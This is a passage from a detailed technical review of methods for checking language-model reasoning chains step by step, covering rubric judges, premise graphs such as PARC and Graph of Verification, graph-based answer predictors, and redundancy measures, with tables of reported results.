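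The score can be wrong even if every verdict is correct. In the example, the pitfall subtracts 1 point and the bonus adds 1. A student who forgot the 2 would still have avoided solving for *x* and *y*, so if the judge assigned both items to the same step, the bonus would cancel the penalty.

Rewarding individual steps raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when the rubric gave one score for the whole solution. This is weak evidence about the judge itself, because the average was still 71.0% with a much smaller judge of 4 billion parameters.

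### Agreement with people

Xie and colleagues also compared their judge with human annotations on 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. The judge and the annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 55%, so the answers were much more evenly split between yes and no than in the court study by Raina and colleagues.

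When both the judge and the annotators assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because solutions averaged only 1.6 to 3.6 steps on the benchmarks Xie and colleagues describe, and random guessing among three steps would be right a third of the time. The annotators were also two of the paper's authors, so they may have read the rubric items more in line with the judge's instructions than outsiders would have.

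Independent evidence comes from *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which tests reasoning over several documents. A judge model applied four pass-or-fail checks to each of 500 chains, and two annotators applied the same checks. Average agreement was 93.0%, with a kappa of 0.78. The published counts also show how many of the faults that people found the judge found too:

| Check | Chains that people failed | Judge also failed | Kappa |
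|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning follows its plan | 93 | 78 (84%) | 0.81 |
| The evidence supports the reasoning | 108 | 83 (77%) | 0.75 |
| The answer follows from the reasoning | 80 | 71 (89%) | 0.86 |
| The chain cites the right documents | 113 | 80 (71%) | 0.70 |

Despite 93% agreement, the judge still missed about a fifth of the faults. The researchers also used the same judge model to train the system that wrote the chains, so that system may have learned to produce faults that this judge overlooks.

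A few other studies report similar agreement. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), a judge with a separate rubric for each task matched a human auditor on 94.6% of 400 outputs, with a kappa of 0.89. One of its misses was a chain that put 18.13 in a range starting at 18.5. A single question about the two numbers would probably have caught this error. For *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a medical student checked 355 steps of medical reasoning, and kappa was above 0.66 on both criteria.

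Narrow questions seem easier to agree on than broad ones. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), a judge and an expert agreed on 76.7% of reasoning chains, where each chain had to meet every criterion in four categories. They agreed on 96.6% of a teacher's questions to a student, where the judge only had to decide whether a question led to the right inference without giving it away. The tasks differ, but requiring a chain to meet every criterion also makes disagreement more likely. For example, two judges who agreed 94% of the time on each of four independent criteria would agree on all four only 78% of the time.

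Human judges also agree less about individual steps than about milestones or final answers. For *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts labelled 300 model solutions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 on whether a step was right, 0.88 on whether a solution had reached a given milestone and 0.97 on the final answer. A checklist of milestones may therefore be more reliable than a verdict on each step, though it shows less about where a solution went wrong.

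Scores on a scale are harder to compare with these results. The judge in *Filtered Reasoning Score* rated four qualities from 1 to 5 and came within one point of human annotators 78% of the time. This is a lenient test, since a judge that always answered 3 would count as agreeing whenever the human score was 2, 3 or 4.

### Objections to separate questions

If a model misreads a sub-question the same way every time, its new answers will all match the original wrong one, and the step will get full confidence. A judge can be much more consistent than accurate. When Xie and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each of ten solutions, its verdicts on rubric items matched 98.3% of the time, well above its 89.3% agreement with people. Repeating the question would therefore probably not remove most of its disagreements with people.

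A model is more likely to notice a mistake when it answers a narrow question without seeing its old answer than when it rereads its own chain. SSR's higher detection rate for wrong chains supports this, since the same model did both kinds of checking. A different model would probably help more if it didn't share the first model's misunderstanding.

A more basic problem is that questions drawn from a chain's steps may miss what the chain leaves out. The problem about Peter asks for the number of visits, but a chain could correctly work out that he spends 21 dollars on tickets and give 21 as its answer. Every question about its steps would still get a matching answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) is about chains like this, whose steps are sound but don't answer the question. Its annotators judged in separate passes whether the steps were sound, whether the reasoning addressed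 the question, whether it led to the submitted answer, and whether that answer was correct. They did not see the submitted answer during the first two passes, so it could not influence their view of the steps.

The obvious remedy is to ask questions about the whole chain, as SSR's plan check does. Rubrics can also list the steps a solution should contain, but they can't anticipate everything. In the solutions with wrong answers that Xie and colleagues examined, the judge found only 24.2% of the listed pitfalls. Solutions with right answers contained only 74.2% of the expected steps, most likely because some took another route or didn't write out an easy step, so a low rubric score doesn't prove that a solution is bad.

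The number of model calls grows with the number of questions. If a chain has eight sub-questions and the model answers each five more times, the answers take 40 calls, comparing them takes eight, and splitting the chain takes one. A plain judge needs one call. A checklist can take far fewer calls than separate questions because the model can answer all the items at once, as in the work of Xie and colleagues, but then one answer may influence the next.

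Shi and colleagues acknowledge the expense, but on AIME 2025 SSR still produced more correct answers than Self-Refine for the same money. The case for SSR is weaker when only a grade is needed, because the plain judge was both cheaper and better at separating correct chains from incorrect ones. Asking the step questions only about chains that pass an ordinary critique cuts the cost, with mixed effects on accuracy. Compared with asking them in every round, this did better on four of five tasks with GPT-5 mini but worse on all three tasks tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

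## Checking each step against its premises

Socratic Self-Refine tests a step by answering its sub-question again. A grader can instead check whether the step follows from its premises. This requires identifying which earlier lines the step uses.

### Premise sets

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps with two properties. The set is sufficient, because a reader could check the step from it alone. It is also minimal, because the reader could no longer check the step if any member were missing. If *P*ᵢ is the premise set of step *s*ᵢ, and *F* is 1 when the step is checkable and 0 when it isn't, then

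*F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1, and *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ without *s*ⱼ) = 0 for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ.

The question counts as step 0, so it can be a premise too.

Taken literally, this definition can make the sets too small. Suppose a correct solution to the cinema problem first finds that a visit costs 14 dollars and then writes 42 / 14 = 3. A reader who can add 7 and 7 could check the division from the question alone, so the step about the cost of a visit would not be a premise. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this in their prompt by asking the models which steps the new one "directly relies on". The set also need not be unique. If a chain states the cost of a visit twice, either statement could serve as the premise.

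### Turning a chain into a graph

Their method is called PARC, short for Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains, and has four stages:

1. For each step, a model reads the question and the earlier steps and lists the premises.
2. The model checks the step's arithmetic, seeing only the step itself.
3. The model checks the step's logic, seeing the question, the premises and the step. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct.
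4. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

The faulty chain about Peter's cinema visits gives this graph, with arrows running from premises to the steps that use them:

```
question ──→ step 1 ──→ step 2 ──→ step 3
   │                      ↑          ↑
   └──────────────────────┴──────────┘
```

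| Step | Premises | Arithmetic | Logic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He spends 7 × 2 = 14 dollars on popcorn | question | correct | does not follow | native error |
| 2. That leaves 42 − 14 = 28 dollars for films | question, step 1 | correct | follows | accumulation error |
| 3. He can go 28 / 7 = 4 times | question, step 2 | correct | follows | accumulation error |

The logic check on step 1 is the important one because nothing in the question supports the 2, so it should also catch the lucky guess in the 28-dollar version, which the separate question about popcorn missed.

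Step 3 is less clear-cut, because its four visits need more popcorn than was paid for in step 1. But step 1 is not a premise of step 3, so the model checking step 3 can't detect the conflict.

A chain can also contain several native errors. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a runner, Finley, who starts a race in 1st place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls back 3 and moves ahead 1. She finishes 6th. The chain treats every move as a loss of places, so it goes from 1st to 6th, 8th, 11th and 12th. Under PARC's definitions, the move to 8th is a native error, the move to 11th is an accumulation error and the move to 12th is another native error. Correcting only the first mistake would still give the wrong answer, 8th place.

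### Natural Program and the lenient judge

The idea of showing a grader only the premises goes back at least to Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to judge whole chains, using 50 valid and 50 flawed chains for each of six datasets. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, the model accepted 97% of the valid chains but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, close to chance.

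Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was distracting the judge. So they had the model write its chains in a format called Natural Program, which numbers the facts in the question and makes each step cite the lines it uses. When checking a step, the judge sees only that step and the lines it cites. With this format and one worked example, the judge accepted 85% of valid chains and rejected 54% of flawed ones. On GSM8K, both figures were 84%.

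The method barely worked on Last Letters, a task where the model joins the last letters of several words. The judge rejected only 6% of flawed chains. Each step in this task depends on all the earlier ones, so the method can leave out little when checking it.

The judge also missed some misreadings of the question, even when it had the relevant fact. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives more pennies, and the task is to find how many pennies she now has. The chain converted the quarters into 250 pennies, although the question was about the number of coins.

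Conversely, a wrong citation can lead the judge to reject a correct calculation. In another example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The chain correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the second fact, and the judge rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count the rejection as a success because the citation was wrong, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the calculation is sound.

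Natural Program can check only chains written in its own format. PARC finds the premises after a chain is written, so it can grade ordinary chains, but its results depend on how well a model can find premises.

### Can models find the premises?

To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 chains written by Llama 3.1 8B for problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH collection and two other sets. Some chains contain planted errors. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the authors checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premise labels in 4 and with the error labels in 5.

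In the table, recall is the percentage of the labelled premises that a model found, and precision is the percentage of its listed premises that matched the labels.

| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 81.3 | 96.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 | 65.6 | 82.4 | 51.0 |
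| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

Recall matters more than precision here, because an extra premise does little harm but a missing one can make a sound step impossible to check. The three larger models had recall above 90% on every dataset except MATH, where GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B fell just short. But the average chain has about 11 premise links, so 90% recall still means roughly one missing link per chain. The premise sets also weren't minimal in practice. On MATH, about three in ten of the premises the larger models listed were unnecessary.

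Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. For an eight-step chain, this takes 36 queries instead of 8, counting the question as a step. On GSM8K chains with correct answers, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. The model often marked steps as premises when the current step used them only indirectly. Whether a premise is necessary depends on what else is in the set, so judging one pair at a time is a poor way to find a minimal set.

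### How much PARC improves error detection

The comparison method, called full context, shows the model the question, all the earlier steps and the current step, then asks for one verdict: correct, mathematical error, logical error or accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues merged the mathematical and logical errors when they scored the results, because models often confused the two. These are the average percentages of steps that each model classified correctly:

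| Model | GSM8K, full context | GSM8K, PARC | MATH, full context | MATH, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |

PARC did better in every case except with the smallest model on MATH. Replacing the models' own premises with o1-preview's made little difference to the larger models' scores. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o scored 78.7 with o1-preview's premises and 79.8 with its own.

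The GSM8K chains with wrong answers show where the improvement came from:

| Type of step | Llama 70B, full context | Llama 70B, PARC | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The largest gain by far is on accumulation errors. The published averages imply that about 34% of the weight in these chains fell on correct steps, 36% on native errors and 30% on accumulation errors. GPT-4o's overall score on these chains rose by 11.4 points, from 53.8 to 65.2, and the gain on accumulation errors accounts for about 9.6 of those points. It accounts for a similar share of Llama 3.1 70B's improvement.

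This makes the comparison less favourable to PARC than it first appears. The full-context prompt told the model to focus only on whether the current step was valid, and to mark it as correct unless it found a specific error. A step with an accumulation error is valid in itself, so a model that followed this instruction would mark it as correct. But the prompt also defined accumulation errors and offered them as a verdict, so its instructions conflicted. PARC leaves these errors to a program that follows the links. The same program could have used the full-context verdicts on native errors, which might have removed much of the gap.

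The results for native errors are a better test of the checking itself. Llama 3.1 70B gained 14 points on these errors and GPT-4o gained 7. The shorter context may not explain all of these gains, because PARC also uses separate prompts for arithmetic and logic, and these omit the instruction to mark steps as correct by default.

PARC still misses about half of the accumulation errors, partly because it can trace an error only after finding it. If GPT-4o misses a native error, PARC will usually also accept the otherwise sound steps that depend on it.

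### Checking paragraphs with all the earlier text

Fang and colleagues argue that looking for minimal premises is too fragile for ordinary prose. Their method, Graph of Verification (GoV), lets the user choose the granularity (how much text to check at once, from one calculation to a whole paragraph) and the context (how much earlier material to show the model, from only the direct premises to everything it has already checked).

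GoV arranges the units so that each one comes after everything it depends on, then checks them in order and stops at the first error. Fang and colleagues check formal calculations one operation at a time with minimal context, and prose one paragraph at a time with all the earlier paragraphs as context. For prose, the method follows the order of the text, so it doesn't need to build a graph.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the cost of snowshoes for six sled dogs at 12 dollars a pair. The chain of reasoning correctly counts 24 legs but then assigns one pair to each leg, giving 24 × 12 = 288 dollars. A pair covers two legs, so the answer is 144. When the model judged the whole solution at once, it repeated the claim of one pair per leg and approved it. Given only that step to judge, with the earlier steps for reference, it interpreted "pair" correctly and rejected the step.

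#### The number triangle

The test of formal calculation starts with a row of four-digit numbers. Adding each neighbouring pair gives the next row, and this continues until one number is left, so the rows form a triangle. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. For each size of triangle, Fang and colleagues generated 500 examples and gave each a 50% chance of having one digit changed in one of the sums. The reported F1 scores are based on the accuracies on sound and faulty chains.

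| Grader | Method | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | holistic | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GoV | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | holistic | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GoV | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |

The difference for the larger model is very large, but the task strongly favours GoV. Each prompt contains a single sum that a calculator could check, and doesn't show whether the chain copied the numbers correctly from the row above. The smaller model probably does worse partly because false alarms add up over many separate checks, as with Socratic Self-Refine.

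The holistic judge also wrote far less than GoV. In a comparison of token use with Qwen2.5-32B, it wrote about 150 tokens per triangle, while GoV wrote about 2,800. The holistic judge is unlikely to have worked through a large triangle in so little text, so it may have failed less because it was distracted than because it didn't do the sums.

#### ProcessBench

For ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues used ProcessBench, where experts have marked the first error in each solution. The table again shows F1.

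| Grader | GSM8K, holistic | GSM8K, PARC | GSM8K, GoV | MATH, holistic | MATH, PARC | MATH, GoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.6 | – | 78.6 | 54.4 | – | 71.5 |

With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, GoV found the first error in 66.6% of faulty chains, compared with 55.1% for PARC and 43.0% for the holistic judge, but it passed slightly fewer sound chains than the other two methods. PARC did clearly better than the holistic judge on MATH, but slightly worse on GSM8K with two of the three Qwen models.

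Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing from GoV on GSM8K. It found a few more errors but also rejected more solutions that were sound, and the two changes cancelled out. GoV helped much more on MATH, which suggests that splitting up the work helps more when the problems are hard for the grader.

GoV's lead over PARC is less certain than its lead over the holistic judge. Fang and colleagues didn't run PARC, because its code wasn't available. They took its scores from a public rebuttal to PARC's reviewers, so the prompts and other settings may have differed.

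The paper's discussion of the hardest problems, which come from mathematical olympiads, also contains a small mistake. The text gives GoV's F1 with Qwen2.5-32B as 62.2, but the results table gives 65.2. The table is probably right, because the two accuracies it lists, 79.9 and 55.0, give an F1 of 65.2. The 62.2 is the score of the 72-billion-parameter model.

GoV cost about 3.6 times as much as holistic grading on GSM8K and 9.5 times as much on the triangles.

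### Does less context give better checking?

There is good evidence that older models checked chains better one piece at a time. In GoV's tests on prose, the model checked each paragraph separately but still saw all the earlier text. Splitting the work alone was enough to raise F1 by 18 points for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K.

The evidence that a grader should see only the premises is weaker. In the cleanest test, Ling and colleagues kept the Natural Program format and the worked example but changed what the model saw. The first row of the table shows their earlier test on ordinary chains for comparison.

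| What GPT-3.5 Turbo judged | Valid chains accepted | Flawed chains rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| Each step, with all the earlier text | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Each step, with only its premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Each step, with only its premises and no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Judging the steps separately largely fixed the model's leniency, but it also made the model reject a third of the valid chains. Hiding the irrelevant lines mainly reduced these wrong rejections. It raised the rejection rate for flawed chains by only 6 points on average and lowered it on two of the six datasets. The most extreme case was a set of questions about dates, where the model accepted 90% of valid chains when it saw only the premises but 26% when it saw all the earlier text. So extra context can make a judge stricter instead of more lenient.

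Removing the worked example lowered the average by 16 points, more than the 12 points lost by restoring the irrelevant lines. Differences this large make it risky to compare graders whose prompts differ in several ways, as in the tests of PARC and GoV.

A model given only a step's premises can also miss contradictions. In Golovneva and colleagues' reactor example, two steps contradict each other about where the graphite is. If neither step is a premise of the other, the model will never compare them.

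Stronger models may have less need to be limited to a step's premises. The reference error labels in PERL, used to test premise-only checking, came from o1-preview, which read each solution as a whole. The authors found problems in only 5 of the 71 samples they checked, though o1-preview also had the correct answer, which must have made the job easier.

On this evidence, splitting up a chain is a sensible default for a grader that would otherwise miss errors. Finding each step's premises is also worthwhile, because it lets the grader trace accumulation errors. But the grader can do this and still show the model the earlier text. Hiding that text makes most sense when the model has proved easily distracted in a trial on labelled chains.

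### Newer graders

Later papers still differ in how much context they give the model that checks a step. *SAFE* (2026), which checks answers that combine facts from several documents, gives its trained grader all the reasoning so far plus the current step. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) extracts graphs from several chains for the same problem, lines up similar steps and looks for disagreements. A model then settles each disagreement using only the original problem statement, so an earlier mistake in either chain can't mislead it. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) uses premise checks to prepare training data. A model rewrites a reasoning graph if any step is inconsistent with the steps it depends on.

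Other methods give more informative verdicts. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates steps into formal logic and distinguishes those that contradict their premises from those that merely lack support, with a separate category for steps it can't translate. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that search for information. This distinction is useful because an unsupported step may need only another source, while a contradiction means that something is wrong.

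*LCoT-GV* (2026) points out that most graph-based methods were designed for fairly short chains. Reasoning models now write much longer ones, often with false starts and corrections. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing PARC's approach on such chains. Its system, ReasonDiag, uses PARC's method to find premises, then checks facts by searching the web and checks logic with Z3, a program that can test formal statements automatically.

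They tested it with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 13 long reasoning chains. People had labelled the 1,171 sentences that contained a checkable claim. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no verdict on each sentence | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5, adapted prompt from an earlier benchmark | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

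ReasonDiag found more of the errors, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and a simple prompt had a better F1. Some of the false alarms result from deliberate choices. The system flags a claim if its search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, and the logic check can fail a step for leaving out a minor assumption. Chen and colleagues accept this because they expect a person to review the warnings. The two GPT-5 prompts also gave very different results, so the wording of the prompt may matter more than whether the system uses premises. All of these figures are imprecise because the test used only 13 chains.

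The links between steps can help that person even when the automatic verdicts are unreliable. In one trial, a participant examined a reasoning chain by DeepSeek-R1 about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. The model first gave some figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps treated the same figures as fact, without new evidence. A logic check that assumes a step's premises are correct could pass each of those later steps. The participant followed the links back and found that they all depended on a guess.

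## What the shape of a reasoning graph reveals

Mukherjee and colleagues use a reasoning graph to choose what a model reads when it checks a step, and Fang and colleagues use one to order the checks. In both methods, a model reads the text and gives the verdict. Other researchers treat the shape of the graph itself as evidence. They look at how many steps a chain has, where it branches, how many earlier results a step combines and how often the chain returns to points already settled.

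Different studies use features of a reasoning graph to predict whether the final answer is correct, how much of the chain was necessary, or whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote. Success at predicting one of these doesn't imply success at predicting the others.

### Predicting the answer with CoT2Graph

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to predict whether a chain ends in the right answer without using its text. They worked mainly with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their method, CoT2Graph, has four stages:

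1. A program splits the chain at words such as "so", "wait" and "however", and merges very short fragments with the next step.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads each pair of steps and decides how the earlier one contributes to the later one. The options are inference, background information, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition and no link. It also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10.
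3. A program merges steps that repeat each other.
4. A graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as its input, predicts whether the final answer is correct.

The chains from one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged 62 steps, which makes almost 1,900 pairs for Llama to read.

The network starts with six numbers for each step, which describe its position in the chain and its incoming and outgoing links. It then updates these numbers using the steps that link to it. If *h*ⱼ holds the numbers for step *j*, the new numbers for step *i* are

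*h*ᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ *W* *h*ⱼ),

where the sum covers step *i* itself and every step with a link into it. Training sets the matrix *W* and the rule for the weights αⱼᵢ, which depend partly on the type and strength of each link, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After two rounds of this, the network averages over all the steps and turns the result into a probability that the answer is right.

The table shows how often each method predicted correctly, as a percentage. The length-only method is a logistic regression.

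| Model that wrote the chains | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

LCoT2Tree, an earlier method by Jiang and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to outline the task and assign each part of the chain to a stage of the outline. A part that moves to a later stage goes below the previous part in the tree, while a part that returns to an earlier stage starts a branch higher up. Each point in a tree has only one parent, so LCoT2Tree can't show a step that combines two earlier results. CoT2Graph can show such steps, which may explain its lead.

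CoT2Graph's lead over LCoT2Tree is small, though. Each test used 100 chains, so CoT2Graph made only about two more correct predictions per test. Banfi and colleagues also didn't compare it with always guessing the more common outcome. On the 7B model's chains, its accuracy was 70.5%, but its macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, was only 62.0. The accuracy is therefore probably partly due to one outcome being more common.

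The predictions were still useful for choosing between solutions. Banfi and colleagues had the 7B model answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, five times each. A randomly chosen attempt was right 43.2% of the time, and the attempt that CoT2Graph rated highest was right 54.5% of the time, 2.9 points more than with the best method that didn't use a graph. If the test covered only the 30% of questions held back from training, that 2.9-point lead is about five questions.

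Banfi and colleagues also examined which steps most influenced the network. In correct chains, these were mostly in the first quarter, where the model was planning and dividing up the task. In incorrect chains, they were nearer the middle and often combined many earlier steps. Combining too many steps at once may cause mistakes, but harder questions may both require more combining and lead to more mistakes for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

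### Why shape cannot show a false fact

Suppose one chain about Peter's cinema visits contains the steps "One visit costs 7 + 7 = 14 dollars" and "He can go 42 / 14 = 3 times". Another contains "One visit costs 7 + 7 = 21 dollars" and "He can go 42 / 21 = 2 times". Both have this graph:

```
question ──→ cost of a visit ──→ number of visits
   └─────────────────────────────────↑
```

A network that receives only the graph gets the same input for both chains, so it must give them the same score. More training can't change this, because the number that makes the second chain wrong isn't in the input.

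Redundancy is different because it concerns how a step relates to other steps. If no later step uses a step, it has no outgoing links, which the network can detect.

Banfi and colleagues tested for both kinds of fault by training a second network to predict labels GPT-5 Mini gave to individual steps. On the 14B model's chains, the network identified 66.5% of the redundant steps and 65.2% of the relevant ones, compared with about half by guessing. It found only 7.9% of the steps labelled as hallucinated, a label that covers wrong calculations as well as unsupported claims.

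Random guessing among the three labels would score higher than the network's 7.9%. The network must have labelled nearly all these steps as something else, most likely correct, because correct steps were much more common in training. The result therefore fits the argument about shape, but a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, such as AUROC, would better test whether the graph contained any signal.

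Errors can still affect the graph's shape indirectly. A model that notices a mistake may go back and try again, which adds links and branches. Banfi and colleagues also found that hallucinated steps were about 7 percentage points more likely than correct steps to come before something they depended on. A false statement that the model never questions may show neither of these signs.

### How much of the signal comes from shape

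The network in CoT2Graph doesn't take the text as input, but Llama uses the text to label the links. When Banfi and colleagues removed the link types and kept the links, accuracy on the 7B model's chains fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, about the same as using length alone. Hiding only the "inference" label lowered accuracy to 63.0%. Assigning that label requires determining whether one step follows directly from another, which is close to judging validity. Llama might label a step differently if it claims that 7 + 7 is 21, but the error would then have been detected from the text.

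Results from *LCoT-GV* also cast doubt on shape alone. This method uses a small classifier to link steps that entail or contradict each other, then trains a graph network to predict whether the answer is right. The network normally receives a numerical representation of each step's text as well. Half of the 8,000 chains have correct answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. These are the percentages for chains written by QwQ-32B:

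| Method | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.8 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| LCoT2Tree | 77.6 | 68.6 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| LCoT-GV, without text | 52.3 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 50.3 |
| LCoT-GV, with text | 70.6 | 79.9 | 88.8 | 72.4 |

Without the text, LCoT-GV did little better than chance except on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. I doubt this shows that shape is uninformative. The network still received each step's position, so it should have been able to estimate the chain's length. Yet length alone did much better on every dataset, so the training may have failed. The graphs also vary less than those in CoT2Graph because each new step can have at most three entailment links and two contradiction links to earlier steps.

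With the text included, LCoT-GV was clearly ahead on science and programming but did worse than length alone on MATH, probably because the small classifier handles mathematical statements poorly. Its reported average lead over LCoT2Tree across two models is 1.9 points, but the individual scores in the same table give a lead of 1.0.

### Measuring redundant reasoning with CoTJudger

A graph may be better suited to measuring unnecessary reasoning. In *CoTJudger*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest part of a chain that still supports its answer. GPT-5 divides the chain into steps, labels each step's role and identifies every step that states an answer. It also checks those answers, except in programming tasks, where the system runs the code instead.

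A program then links each step to the next, apart from steps that GPT-5 considers irrelevant, and adds other links according to their roles:

- If a step confirms an earlier one, a shortcut skips the confirmation.
- If a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut leads from just before the mistake to the correction.
- If a step rejects an earlier one without correcting it, a shortcut skips everything from the rejected step to the rejection.
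- If a step tries a new approach, a shortcut leads there from just before the old approach.

Backward links record what each check or correction refers to. A step that repeats another gets a link to itself. The program lists the forward routes from the start to each correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads them in that order and accepts the first route from which the answer follows.

Suppose a model solves the cinema problem like this:

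1. One visit costs 7 + 7 = 14 dollars.
2. Peter buys one ticket and one popcorn each time, so 14 is right.
3. He can go 42 / 14 = 3 times.
4. The answer is 3.

The forward links are:

```
step 1 ──→ step 2 ──→ step 3 ──→ step 4
  └─────────────────────↑
```

The shortest path to a correct answer contains steps 1 and 3. With *V* steps in the chain and *L* on the shortest path, the redundancy ratio is

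*R* = (*V* − *L*) / *V*.

A chain of 4 steps with a path of 2 has a ratio of (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. A chain of 20 steps with a path of 8 would have a ratio of 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The average ratio ranged from 0.333 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.865 for Qwen3-Max. The table shows averages for five of the models. The ratio is averaged over individual chains, so it doesn't follow directly from the other columns.

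| Model | Tokens | Steps | Steps on shortest path | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 0.333 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 0.336 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 0.865 |

Gemini's ratio may be low because its reasoning was summarized, not because it reasons efficiently. Its chains average about 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1, most likely because Google's interface provides a summary of the reasoning while the token count covers the full reasoning. A summary would already leave out most repetition and abandoned attempts.

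Li and colleagues also suggest that smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning chains inherit its redundancy and may amplify it. The six such models they tested had ratios between 0.699 and 0.754, all lower than DeepSeek-R1's. These results are consistent with the smaller models inheriting redundancy, but don't support the idea that they amplify it.

In a validation test, three runs of the method on 2,688 chains produced step counts, roles and detected answers that were 94.2% consistent on average. This shows that GPT-5 produces similar results each time, but it could be repeating the same mistakes.

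They then had GPT-5 rewrite each shortest path as fluent text, leaving out the final answer, and gave the text to the model that had written the chain. The model reached its original answer 95.1% of the time. But a path exists only if the chain contains a correct answer, so these were mostly questions the model could already solve, and it might often have given the same answer without the path. Giving the model only the question would have shown how much the path contributed.

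The ratio also counts every check that finds no error as redundant, because the path can skip it. That is reasonable in hindsight, but the check could have found an error, so a lower ratio is not always better. The ratio also doesn't apply to chains that never reach a correct answer.

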